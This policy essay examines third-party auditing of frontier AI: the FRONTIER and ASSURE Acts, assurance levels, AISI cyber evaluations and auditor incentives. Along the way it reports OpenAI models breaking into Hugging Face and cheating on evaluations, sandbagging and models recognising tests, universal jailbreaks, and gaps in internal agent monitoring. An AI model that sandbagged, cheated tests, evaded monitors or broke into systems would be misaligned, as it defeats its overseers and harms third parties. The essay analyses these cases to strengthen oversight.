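An IVO could keep its license after a model it had verified failed, provided it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This rule is fair, but it could encourage IVOs to write defensive reports. An IVO that listed 200 possible weaknesses would be better protected than one that named the five most important, even though the shorter report would be more useful to the developer and the government.

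A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that resulted from its willful misconduct. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Few organizations would do this work without some protection, because a firm that earned $20 million a year from audits could not pay for a $10 billion disaster. But IVOs would also escape the bill's fines for breaking the verification rules, which apply only to developers, so the main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its license.

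### Following a plan and having a good one

The FRONTIER Act also requires a simpler annual compliance audit, which applies to large developers as well as very large ones. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and how the company carries it out are good enough.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
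| Question | Does the company follow its safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices adequate? |
| Who may do it | A competent outside party with no financial interest in the company | An organization with a federal license |
| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy | The government and the developer at the same time |

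Suppose a developer commits in its framework to spend three days before each release testing whether the model will help with biological weapons. If it does so, it passes the compliance audit, but an IVO could still conclude that three days is too short to find out whether a skilled attacker can get around the safeguards. A second company that promises thirty days of testing and stops after twenty-eight has departed from its framework, even though it tested for far longer than the first.

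A company that faces only a compliance audit has some reason to promise less in its framework. The bill limits this incentive by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and by requiring a company that significantly changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. Still, a developer that spent $9 billion in three years, just short of the top tier's $10 billion threshold, would not have to show an IVO that its precautions were adequate, even if its best model was as dangerous as OpenAI's.

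Compliance audits would probably begin first, because companies that were already large would have to hire an auditor within a year of enactment, even if the government had not yet licensed any auditors. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, praised the July text's "strong auditing provisions" but wanted improvements, according to a Trahan news release carried by Capitol Releases.

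### The November revision

The July bill went to the U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee and stayed there. On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to her announcement in Targeted News Service. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* notes, and bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors will then have to introduce the revised version as a new bill.

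The main reported change is to the bill's effect on state law. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary* that the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party auditing and independent verification. It named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version would not override stronger state laws, so a state could require more than the federal audits.

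### Audit duties in the states

Of those three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits, and DLA Piper considers it the closest parallel to the federal provisions on IVOs. California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside evaluators. New York's law has similar transparency rules. Both laws let a developer report that no outsider checked its work.

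The laws that Newsom signed in September provide for a registry, which helps companies and customers find an auditor, and a framework for IVOs, which can set expectations for their work. SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor, but Illinois does. If both states kept their rules, a developer could hire the same firm for both purposes, provided that the firm met each state's requirements.

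### Auditors inside the company

On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would go much further. Its central feature is to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). The state would assign these auditors (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026), whereas the FRONTIER Act lets each developer hire its own IVO.

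Bauer-Kahan argues that SB 53 left the public dependent on what companies chose to reveal. It is unclear, for example, whether that law required developers to report any of the past year's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The ASSURE Act would require developers to report such losses of control within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

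Under California's bill, evaluators would go to "large frontier developers", defined as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a compliance audit is $1 billion over 36 months, or about $333 million a year, and its threshold for an IVO is about $3.3 billion a year. California's bill would therefore reach much smaller companies. Because its test is based on spending, it would also cover companies that have no revenue yet, which would address King's objection to the federal tiers.

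Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the ASSURE Act would lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. He strongly supports the bill, though he expects its authors to fix some technical problems. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor, which gives the bill a better chance than most first drafts.

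Evaluators who work inside a company can watch staff make decisions instead of reconstructing those decisions months later, which would help with Germer's concern about records. But they may grow too close to the people they watch. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had some examiners working on site at large banks, asked the finance scholar David Beim to review its supervision of those banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too readily to the banks. California could reduce this risk by moving evaluators between companies every year or two, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

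### Too few auditors

Perhaps half a dozen companies would need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, but auditing each one would take a team that understood biology, computer security and the training of frontier models. Many people with those skills work for the developers or have received money from them, so fewer applicants would pass a stricter test of independence.

Europe has had too few approved auditors for medical devices. Manufacturers need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private firm that a national government has approved. When the EU tightened its rules, every notified body had to qualify again, and too few did in time. In March 2023 the EU had to extend a May 2024 deadline for older devices to as late as December 2028, partly to prevent shortages of devices that hospitals needed.

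The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem by not requiring developers to hire an IVO until a year after the first one is licensed. But licensing a single IVO with room for one client would start that year for every developer, so six developers could end up competing for the same small firm. IVOs could hire specialist subcontractors, which would help. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

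A shortage of IVOs also weakens the threat of revoking a license. In 2005 federal prosecutors agreed to defer a criminal case against the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters. Arthur Andersen had collapsed after an indictment three years earlier, and losing KPMG would have left large companies with only three big audit firms. If two IVOs examined every leading AI developer, officials would have similar reasons to hesitate before revoking the license of either one.

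### Competition to be lenient

More IVOs would ease the shortage but could weaken oversight. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete by finding better or cheaper methods, but IVOs might also compete by being lenient, since a developer that dislikes a strict IVO could hire another when the contract ends.

Private examiners can become more lenient when they compete for customers. New York State licenses private garages to check whether cars meet pollution limits. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied 28 million of these tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Those garages were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Becker and Milbourn found a similar pattern among credit rating agencies in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As Fitch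 gained market share, the ratings of its two larger rivals became more generous and predicted defaults less well. In both markets, the customer who wanted a good result chose and paid the examiner, so paying examiners differently might reduce this leniency.

Hadfield and Clark's answer is that government can withdraw the license of a regulator whose clients do badly. This works for car crashes, which are common enough to count, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose the clients of a lenient IVO have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a strict one have a 0.5 percent chance. The chance that five years pass without a catastrophe is:

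lenient IVO: 0.98⁵ ≈ 90 percent

strict IVO: 0.995⁵ ≈ 98 percent

Both IVOs would probably have a perfect record after five years, even though one had allowed four times as much risk as the other. Officials would therefore have to judge the quality of the IVOs' work directly, which would require much of the expertise that the private market was supposed to supply. The FRONTIER Act would help somewhat, because officials could compare reports, study smaller incidents and order a repeat assessment. They could also revoke a license without waiting for a disaster.

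### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The standard IVOs apply could matter as much as who they are. The July text defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An IVO would have to apply this standard when judging a developer's precautions, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

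Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. US agencies value a life at about $13 million when they compare the costs and benefits of safety rules. The expected loss is:

0.01 × 100,000 × $13 million = $13 billion

The benefits are almost four times the expected loss, so the model could pass. Many people would reject a 1 percent chance of 100,000 deaths whatever the benefits, especially because the victims might never have used the model. The "extremely improbable" standard for airliners, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many passengers want to fly.

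The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. In this example, the model passes if the chance of disaster is below about 3.8 percent. One careful IVO might estimate 1 percent and another 5 percent, and the developer would have an incentive to hire the first.

Supporters can reply that every useful technology carries some risk, and that a standard that ignored benefits could keep a model off the market because of a remote danger, even if the model finds new medicines. The FDA weighs benefits against risks when it approves drugs. But a patient who takes a drug usually gets the benefit as well as the risk, while an AI catastrophe could harm people who got nothing from the model.

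The standard also lets a developer skip precautions that cost less than the losses they would prevent, a weakness Congress could correct while still comparing total benefits with total risk. In the example, a $100 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $6.5 billion in expected losses, yet the model would pass without it because its total benefits already exceed its total risk. American negligence law has long used a stricter test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. An IVO that applied this test would tell the developer to spend the $100 million.

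## What a safety audit examines, and what it can show

An IVO that applied Judge Hand's test would need to know how likely a disaster was and how much a precaution would reduce the risk. Auditors can't measure either directly. They rely on tests, records and interviews, and how much they can conclude from these depends on what the developer lets them see and how long they have.

### One audit from start to finish

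Suppose a developer says criminals cannot use its new model to break into company networks, and hires an auditor to check. The two first agree on the scope. A narrow audit might cover only the version on sale, while a broader one would include the versions employees use, which may have fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope later, because some problems appear only after the audit begins.

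The auditor also needs a standard, because "cannot" is too vague to test. The standard might be that skilled attackers working for four weeks fail to get the model's help with any of fifty specified tasks. Ideally the auditor writes down the tests and the pass mark before seeing any results, as scientists do when they preregister a study, so that nobody can quietly lower the pass mark after a bad result.

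The developer then gives the auditor access to the model, the records and the employees who ran the company's own tests. The auditor may have to examine sensitive material at the developer's offices. Three investigators for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices looking into the break-in at Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count a refusal of access against the developer unless the developer has a good reason for it.

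The auditor gathers evidence by attacking the model, repeating some of the developer's tests, and comparing the results with company documents and employees' accounts. This work can itself be dangerous. After one of its hacking tests went wrong in 2026, AISI reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behavior in 10 of them. In one, a model proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Auditors of capable models therefore need secure computers as well as good tests.

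Before the auditor finalizes a finding, the developer can correct factual errors and offer more evidence. The report should give the scope, anything the auditor left out, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and how confident the auditor is. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full text, and the public would get a version without sensitive details. Readers of the public version need to know whether the redactions matter. METR said in its Hugging Face report that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

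The developer should then fix the problems, and the auditor should test the fixes. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes gaps that outsiders with deep access found in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). The auditor has to repeat much of the audit whenever the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

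### What auditors look at

A claim that criminals can't misuse a model depends on several parts of the company, and each needs different evidence:

| What the auditor examines | Main question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What could the model do with its safeguards off? | Tests on difficult tasks |
| Safeguards | Can a determined user get around them? | Attacks by skilled testers |
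| Security of the weights | Could someone steal the model? | Simulated break-ins, records of who has access |
| Governance | Who decides on a release, and do staff follow the rules? | Minutes, release checklists, interviews |
| Published claims | Do public statements match the company's own evidence? | Raw test results, repeated tests |

Testers often measure a model's capabilities with its safeguards switched off, since a criminal might find a way around them. A model with a high score may still be safe enough to release if good safeguards keep most people from using the ability. But safeguards that seem strong can fail against a persistent attacker. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of requests, and said it worked against the best-defended systems.

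An audit of the public product alone would miss the danger that someone could steal the model's weights. Even perfect safeguards would then be of little use, because the thief could run the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and they suspect that many cases haven't been made public.

Checking published claims matters most where the law relies on companies to describe their own precautions, as California's SB 53 does. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law lets government bodies verify what companies disclose, but they conclude that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

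An auditor can assess each part of a company correctly and still misjudge the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give several examples. The auditor might examine the best-known model while employees use a riskier one. A developer might loosen a filter the week after the audit. A criminal might split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and make each in a separate chat, so that a test of single conversations would find nothing wrong. They therefore want auditors to judge the whole company, including its records of how it uses computing power, since an unexplained gap could point to a training run that the auditor doesn't know about.

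### What each kind of access allows

With black-box access, an auditor can send requests to a model and read its answers but can't look inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every AI audit should include at least this much access. It provides concrete evidence about the system itself, and auditors can easily repeat their tests. The tests can show that a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular request, but they can't rule out a worse answer to a request that nobody tried.

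Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should also have white-box access, which includes the model's weights and the signals inside it as it works. An auditor can then calculate which changes to a request are most likely to defeat a refusal, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether a seemingly missing ability appears after a little training. If it doesn't, the auditor has stronger evidence, but not proof, that the model lacks the ability.

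To learn how the developer tested the model, auditors also need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests. Suppose a company ran a safety test ten times and published only the best result. An auditor could discover this from the records but not by querying the model. Interviews can add to the records. An employee might explain, for example, that managers usually sign the release checklist after the launch.

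The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be a sensible minimum and still be too little for a rigorous audit. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since a finding of no serious problems means much less after a week of queries than after six months with access to the weights and staff.

Developers have good reason to be careful about giving auditors deep access, because someone could steal a model from an auditor's laptop. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that sees the questions could train its model on them. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic and AISI of software designed to protect both sides during a test. The software has so far worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use, so for now auditors who need deep access will mostly have to work on company premises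 or on monitored computers.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit that commented on the FRONTIER Act's auditing provisions. In January 2026 he and his colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
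|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal information | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals, test records, safety documents and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
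| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Very skilled deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

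The four levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, differ mainly in how much auditors have to take on trust. At AAL-1, they mostly accept what the company tells them and look for obvious problems. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They may catch carelessness or selective reporting, but they still assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving them. At AAL-3, they mostly stop assuming this, and they watch major training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 is for cases where even a hostile party must be able to trust the result, such as an AI agreement between the United States and China.

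Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They expected the two higher levels to take until at least 2027, even if large investments began soon.

They count METR's review of a 2025 risk report by Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. In the report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage the work people gave them. METR examined the argument Anthropic made in the published report. It did not test Anthropic's safety in general or audit the company's compliance with its safety framework.

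The cost estimates are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, but they are small compared with the budgets of the companies involved. A $1 million audit would cost 0.01 percent of the $10 billion in AI spending that helps qualify a developer for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Finding qualified auditors and persuading companies to share their secrets will probably be harder than paying for the audits. When the signers of the White House accord announce their first audits, readers will learn more from the level of assurance than from the fact that an audit took place.

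### A government test of hacking ability

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a demanding capability evaluation of three OpenAI models. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Earlier AISI networks contained a weakness for models to find, but Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy's builders planted none and followed many standard security practices.

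Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with common hacking tools but no valid password. It had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. The testers gave it no guidance beyond this goal. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models experimented, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools.

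| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve runs are enough to rule out luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra really succeeded only 78 percent of the time, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be:

0.78¹² ≈ 5 percent

One can therefore be about 95 percent confident that its true success rate on this network is above 78 percent. It is harder to tell whether it would do as well on a real company's network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.

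Other conditions helped the models. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an intrusion. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A router error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results, so the test didn't measure the most they could do.

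Under OpenAI's own standard, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this standard. The evaluation gives strong evidence about capabilities, but an auditor would still have to examine the safeguards, the security of the weights and OpenAI's decision to release the models. AISI can test some of these separately. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an earlier evaluation that covered a model's safeguards as well as its hacking ability.

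### Why a failed test proves little

A successful break-in shows that a model can break into that network, but a failed attempt may mean only that the testers used the wrong instructions or stopped too soon. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy in AISI's test, but the private evaluator Irregular found that it succeeded on 17 percent of "hard" challenges in a different set of tests that used real software and hardware. Anyone who saw only the AISI result could have underestimated the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39 percent success rate for the newer model on those challenges. Neither model solved an "elite" challenge, which shows only that they failed under Irregular's conditions.

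A test's result can depend on how many tokens testers let the model use. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. AISI set a limit of 2.5 million in February, when it estimated how fast models were improving at hacking. Under that limit, testers would have stopped that run after about 3 percent of its tokens and recorded a failure. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the field seems to advance.

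Evaluators can reduce this problem but not remove it. They can publish the testing budget along with the score and keep raising it until the results stop improving. AISI has released a tool that stops a test early once the estimate is precise or stable, which leaves more computing for uncertain cases. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test models without their safeguards and to use methods strong enough to bring out their full abilities. An auditor's conclusions should reflect how much testing was done. An AAL-1 auditor, for example, should report that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability, not that the model is harmless.

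### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may also do worse on a test than it could. When it does so deliberately, for instance to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring, researchers call this sandbagging. To sandbag only during tests, a model has to recognize when it is being tested, and some models can find clues. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute and one of its human operators, despite attempts to hide this information.

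Auditors don't yet have a reliable way to detect sandbagging. In 2025 AISI tested ten detection methods in a game between two teams. One team trained models, some of which hid their abilities, and the other tried to identify those models. The second team could not reliably tell them apart from models that were weaker. Extra training on the task did bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Such training may still be useful to auditors who only want to know what a model can do, if the developer gives them enough access.

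Scores can also be too high when a model cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds the answer file has not shown that it can solve the problem, although breaking into another company to get the answers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, shows a different dangerous ability. Evaluators therefore need to read what the model did as well as its final score. AISI has published software to help with this, since a single run can take many hours.

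Developers can distort results too, even by accident, if test questions end up in the training data. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to keep an auditor's questions or train on them without permission. Auditors can add distinctive phrases to the questions and later check whether a model has learned them. They can also compare the model they tested with the one on sale, in case the company submitted a safer version.

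### How quickly results go out of date

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on its small, weakly defended test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Less than eight months later, two models succeeded in every attempt against a much better defended network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the new network to last much longer.

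AISI also estimates how long a hacking task, measured by the time a human expert would need, a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Even at the February rate, the increase over a year would be:

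2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

With annual audits, the newest models could thus handle tasks about six times as long as the last audited models can. With a report every six months, as the FRONTIER Act would require from IVOs, they could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. These figures cover a narrow set of hacking tasks, and other abilities may improve more slowly.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year and examine a model whenever the company trains, releases or significantly updates one. Software would monitor for changes that can happen overnight, such as a new filter setting. Each certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covered, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if either changed significantly.

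This would stop a company from advertising an audit of a model it no longer sells, but experts haven't agreed on which changes should cancel a certificate. If every small update did, auditors would never finish, and a developer might put off a useful security fix to keep its certificate valid. A company could weaken its safeguards and keep its certificate if only a new model canceled it.

### The lack of agreed standards

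Auditors have no widely accepted, detailed criteria for deciding whether a frontier model or its developer is safe enough, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. One auditor might give attackers four days to defeat a safeguard, and another four weeks. If the attackers succeed on the tenth day, the first auditor passes the model and the second fails it, even though both did careful work.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that assess AI, has written a first standard, AEF-1, which among other things requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. Such rules make an evaluation more trustworthy but don't specify how safe a model has to be. Government institutes from several countries met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on common methods, and AISI's announcement still referred to "open questions in AI measurement".

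Until better standards exist, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors combine existing laws, industry practice and the company's own promises, and rely on experts for new risks that these don't cover. They want results to be comparable across companies, but they also want auditors to choose their own methods, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and developers would learn to pass it. An auditor could do both by running a common set of tests on every model and spending the rest of the time looking for problems those tests don't cover.

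Even if all auditors used the same tests, someone would still have to decide how often a safeguard may fail before a model fails the audit. Testers can estimate that a safeguard stops 999 of 1,000 attacks, but they have no special authority to decide whether the public should accept the one that succeeds.

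## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Without an agreed pass mark, auditors often have to judge whether a weakness is serious enough to count as a failure. A company that selects and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one next year, has some influence over that judgment, even if it never asks for a favorable report. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that most outside evaluations happen because a developer invites or pays for them. The developer therefore usually sets the terms too.

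Suppose an auditor expects $5 million in future profit from a client and will lose that client if it reports a serious problem. A false pass keeps the client. But if officials discover it, the auditor loses its license and $20 million in profit from all its clients. The false pass pays if the chance of discovery is below:

$5 million ÷ $20 million = 25 percent

If an auditor keeps the client whatever it reports, it loses nothing by reporting honestly, so even a small chance of being caught in a dishonest report makes honesty the better choice.

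Few auditors would cheat deliberately, but they can become lenient without meaning to. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even when they try.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different incentives make auditors more honest comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

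Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

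The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
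- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit:

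| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| New system | 39 percent | 14 percent |

Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining.

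The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. This estimate is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it partly reflects a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

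The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Those plants also risked the most from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when a reading was only slightly over.

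In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors throughout the state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plants nor officials have a say, and the plants pay a fixed price.

### Would it work for AI?

An AI auditor that depends on its clients has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. But the experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think some of them would do little alone. For example, if a central pool paid the auditors but each plant still chose its own, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped.

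An AI auditor's accuracy would be harder to check. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar readings, but two honest teams testing the same model can disagree because one used more computing power or thought of a better attack. A bonus for matching a second team could discourage auditors from trying anything unusual. Checkers could still rerun the tests an auditor recorded and confirm that it read the documents it cited. If six developers each got two reports a year, repeating 20 percent of them would add only two or three assessments.

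Random assignment also works better when there are many auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only two or three firms might have the skills to audit AI developers. An auditor may also need months to understand a frontier developer, so reassigning auditors every year would waste much of their time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where clients are complex. A single three-year term, with no renewal and no early dismissal without good cause, would let the auditor get to know the company without having to please it to keep the job.

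More honest audits may not make AI safer unless bad results have consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they faced closure, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a developer reject an IVO's recommendation if the developer publicly explained why. The experiment is therefore evidence that independent selection and checks can make AI audits more honest, but weaker evidence that they would make developers more careful.

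### Enron, credit ratings and breast implants

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit services. Andersen could therefore have lost both its audit fees and its other fees if it upset Enron's managers.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act bars auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and it has independent directors choose the auditor instead of management. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their own auditors, and Congress did not make them change firms regularly, although three former heads of the SEC had supported the idea. Even so, inspection seems to have improved audits.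 In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect reported more problems at their clients than those it could not.

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, had a similar conflict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid for ratings of the mortgage securities they sold, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Moody's gave thousands of these securities its top rating in 2006 and later downgraded 83 percent of them. The agencies also misjudged house prices, so the conflict doesn't explain all the errors. But Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business to lose.

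In 2010 the Senate voted, with broad support, to create a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the system.

In the third case, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to approve its quality system. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or tested the implants. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time about 300,000 women worldwide had the implants.

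The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on signs of trouble. Newer EU rules require an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Even a certifier chosen by the government might have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and ignored the invoices. AI auditors likewise need the power to inspect material the company hasn't prepared for them.

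### Four ways to choose an AI auditor

| Method | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company choice with conflict rules | The developer | The developer | The auditor may fear losing the client |
| Government assignment | Officials or a random draw | Usually the developer | Officials may favor or punish a company |
| Pooled fees | The manager of a fund | All covered developers | Congress has to create a new institution |
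| Public evaluators | The government | Taxpayers, developers or both | The government may lack skilled staff |

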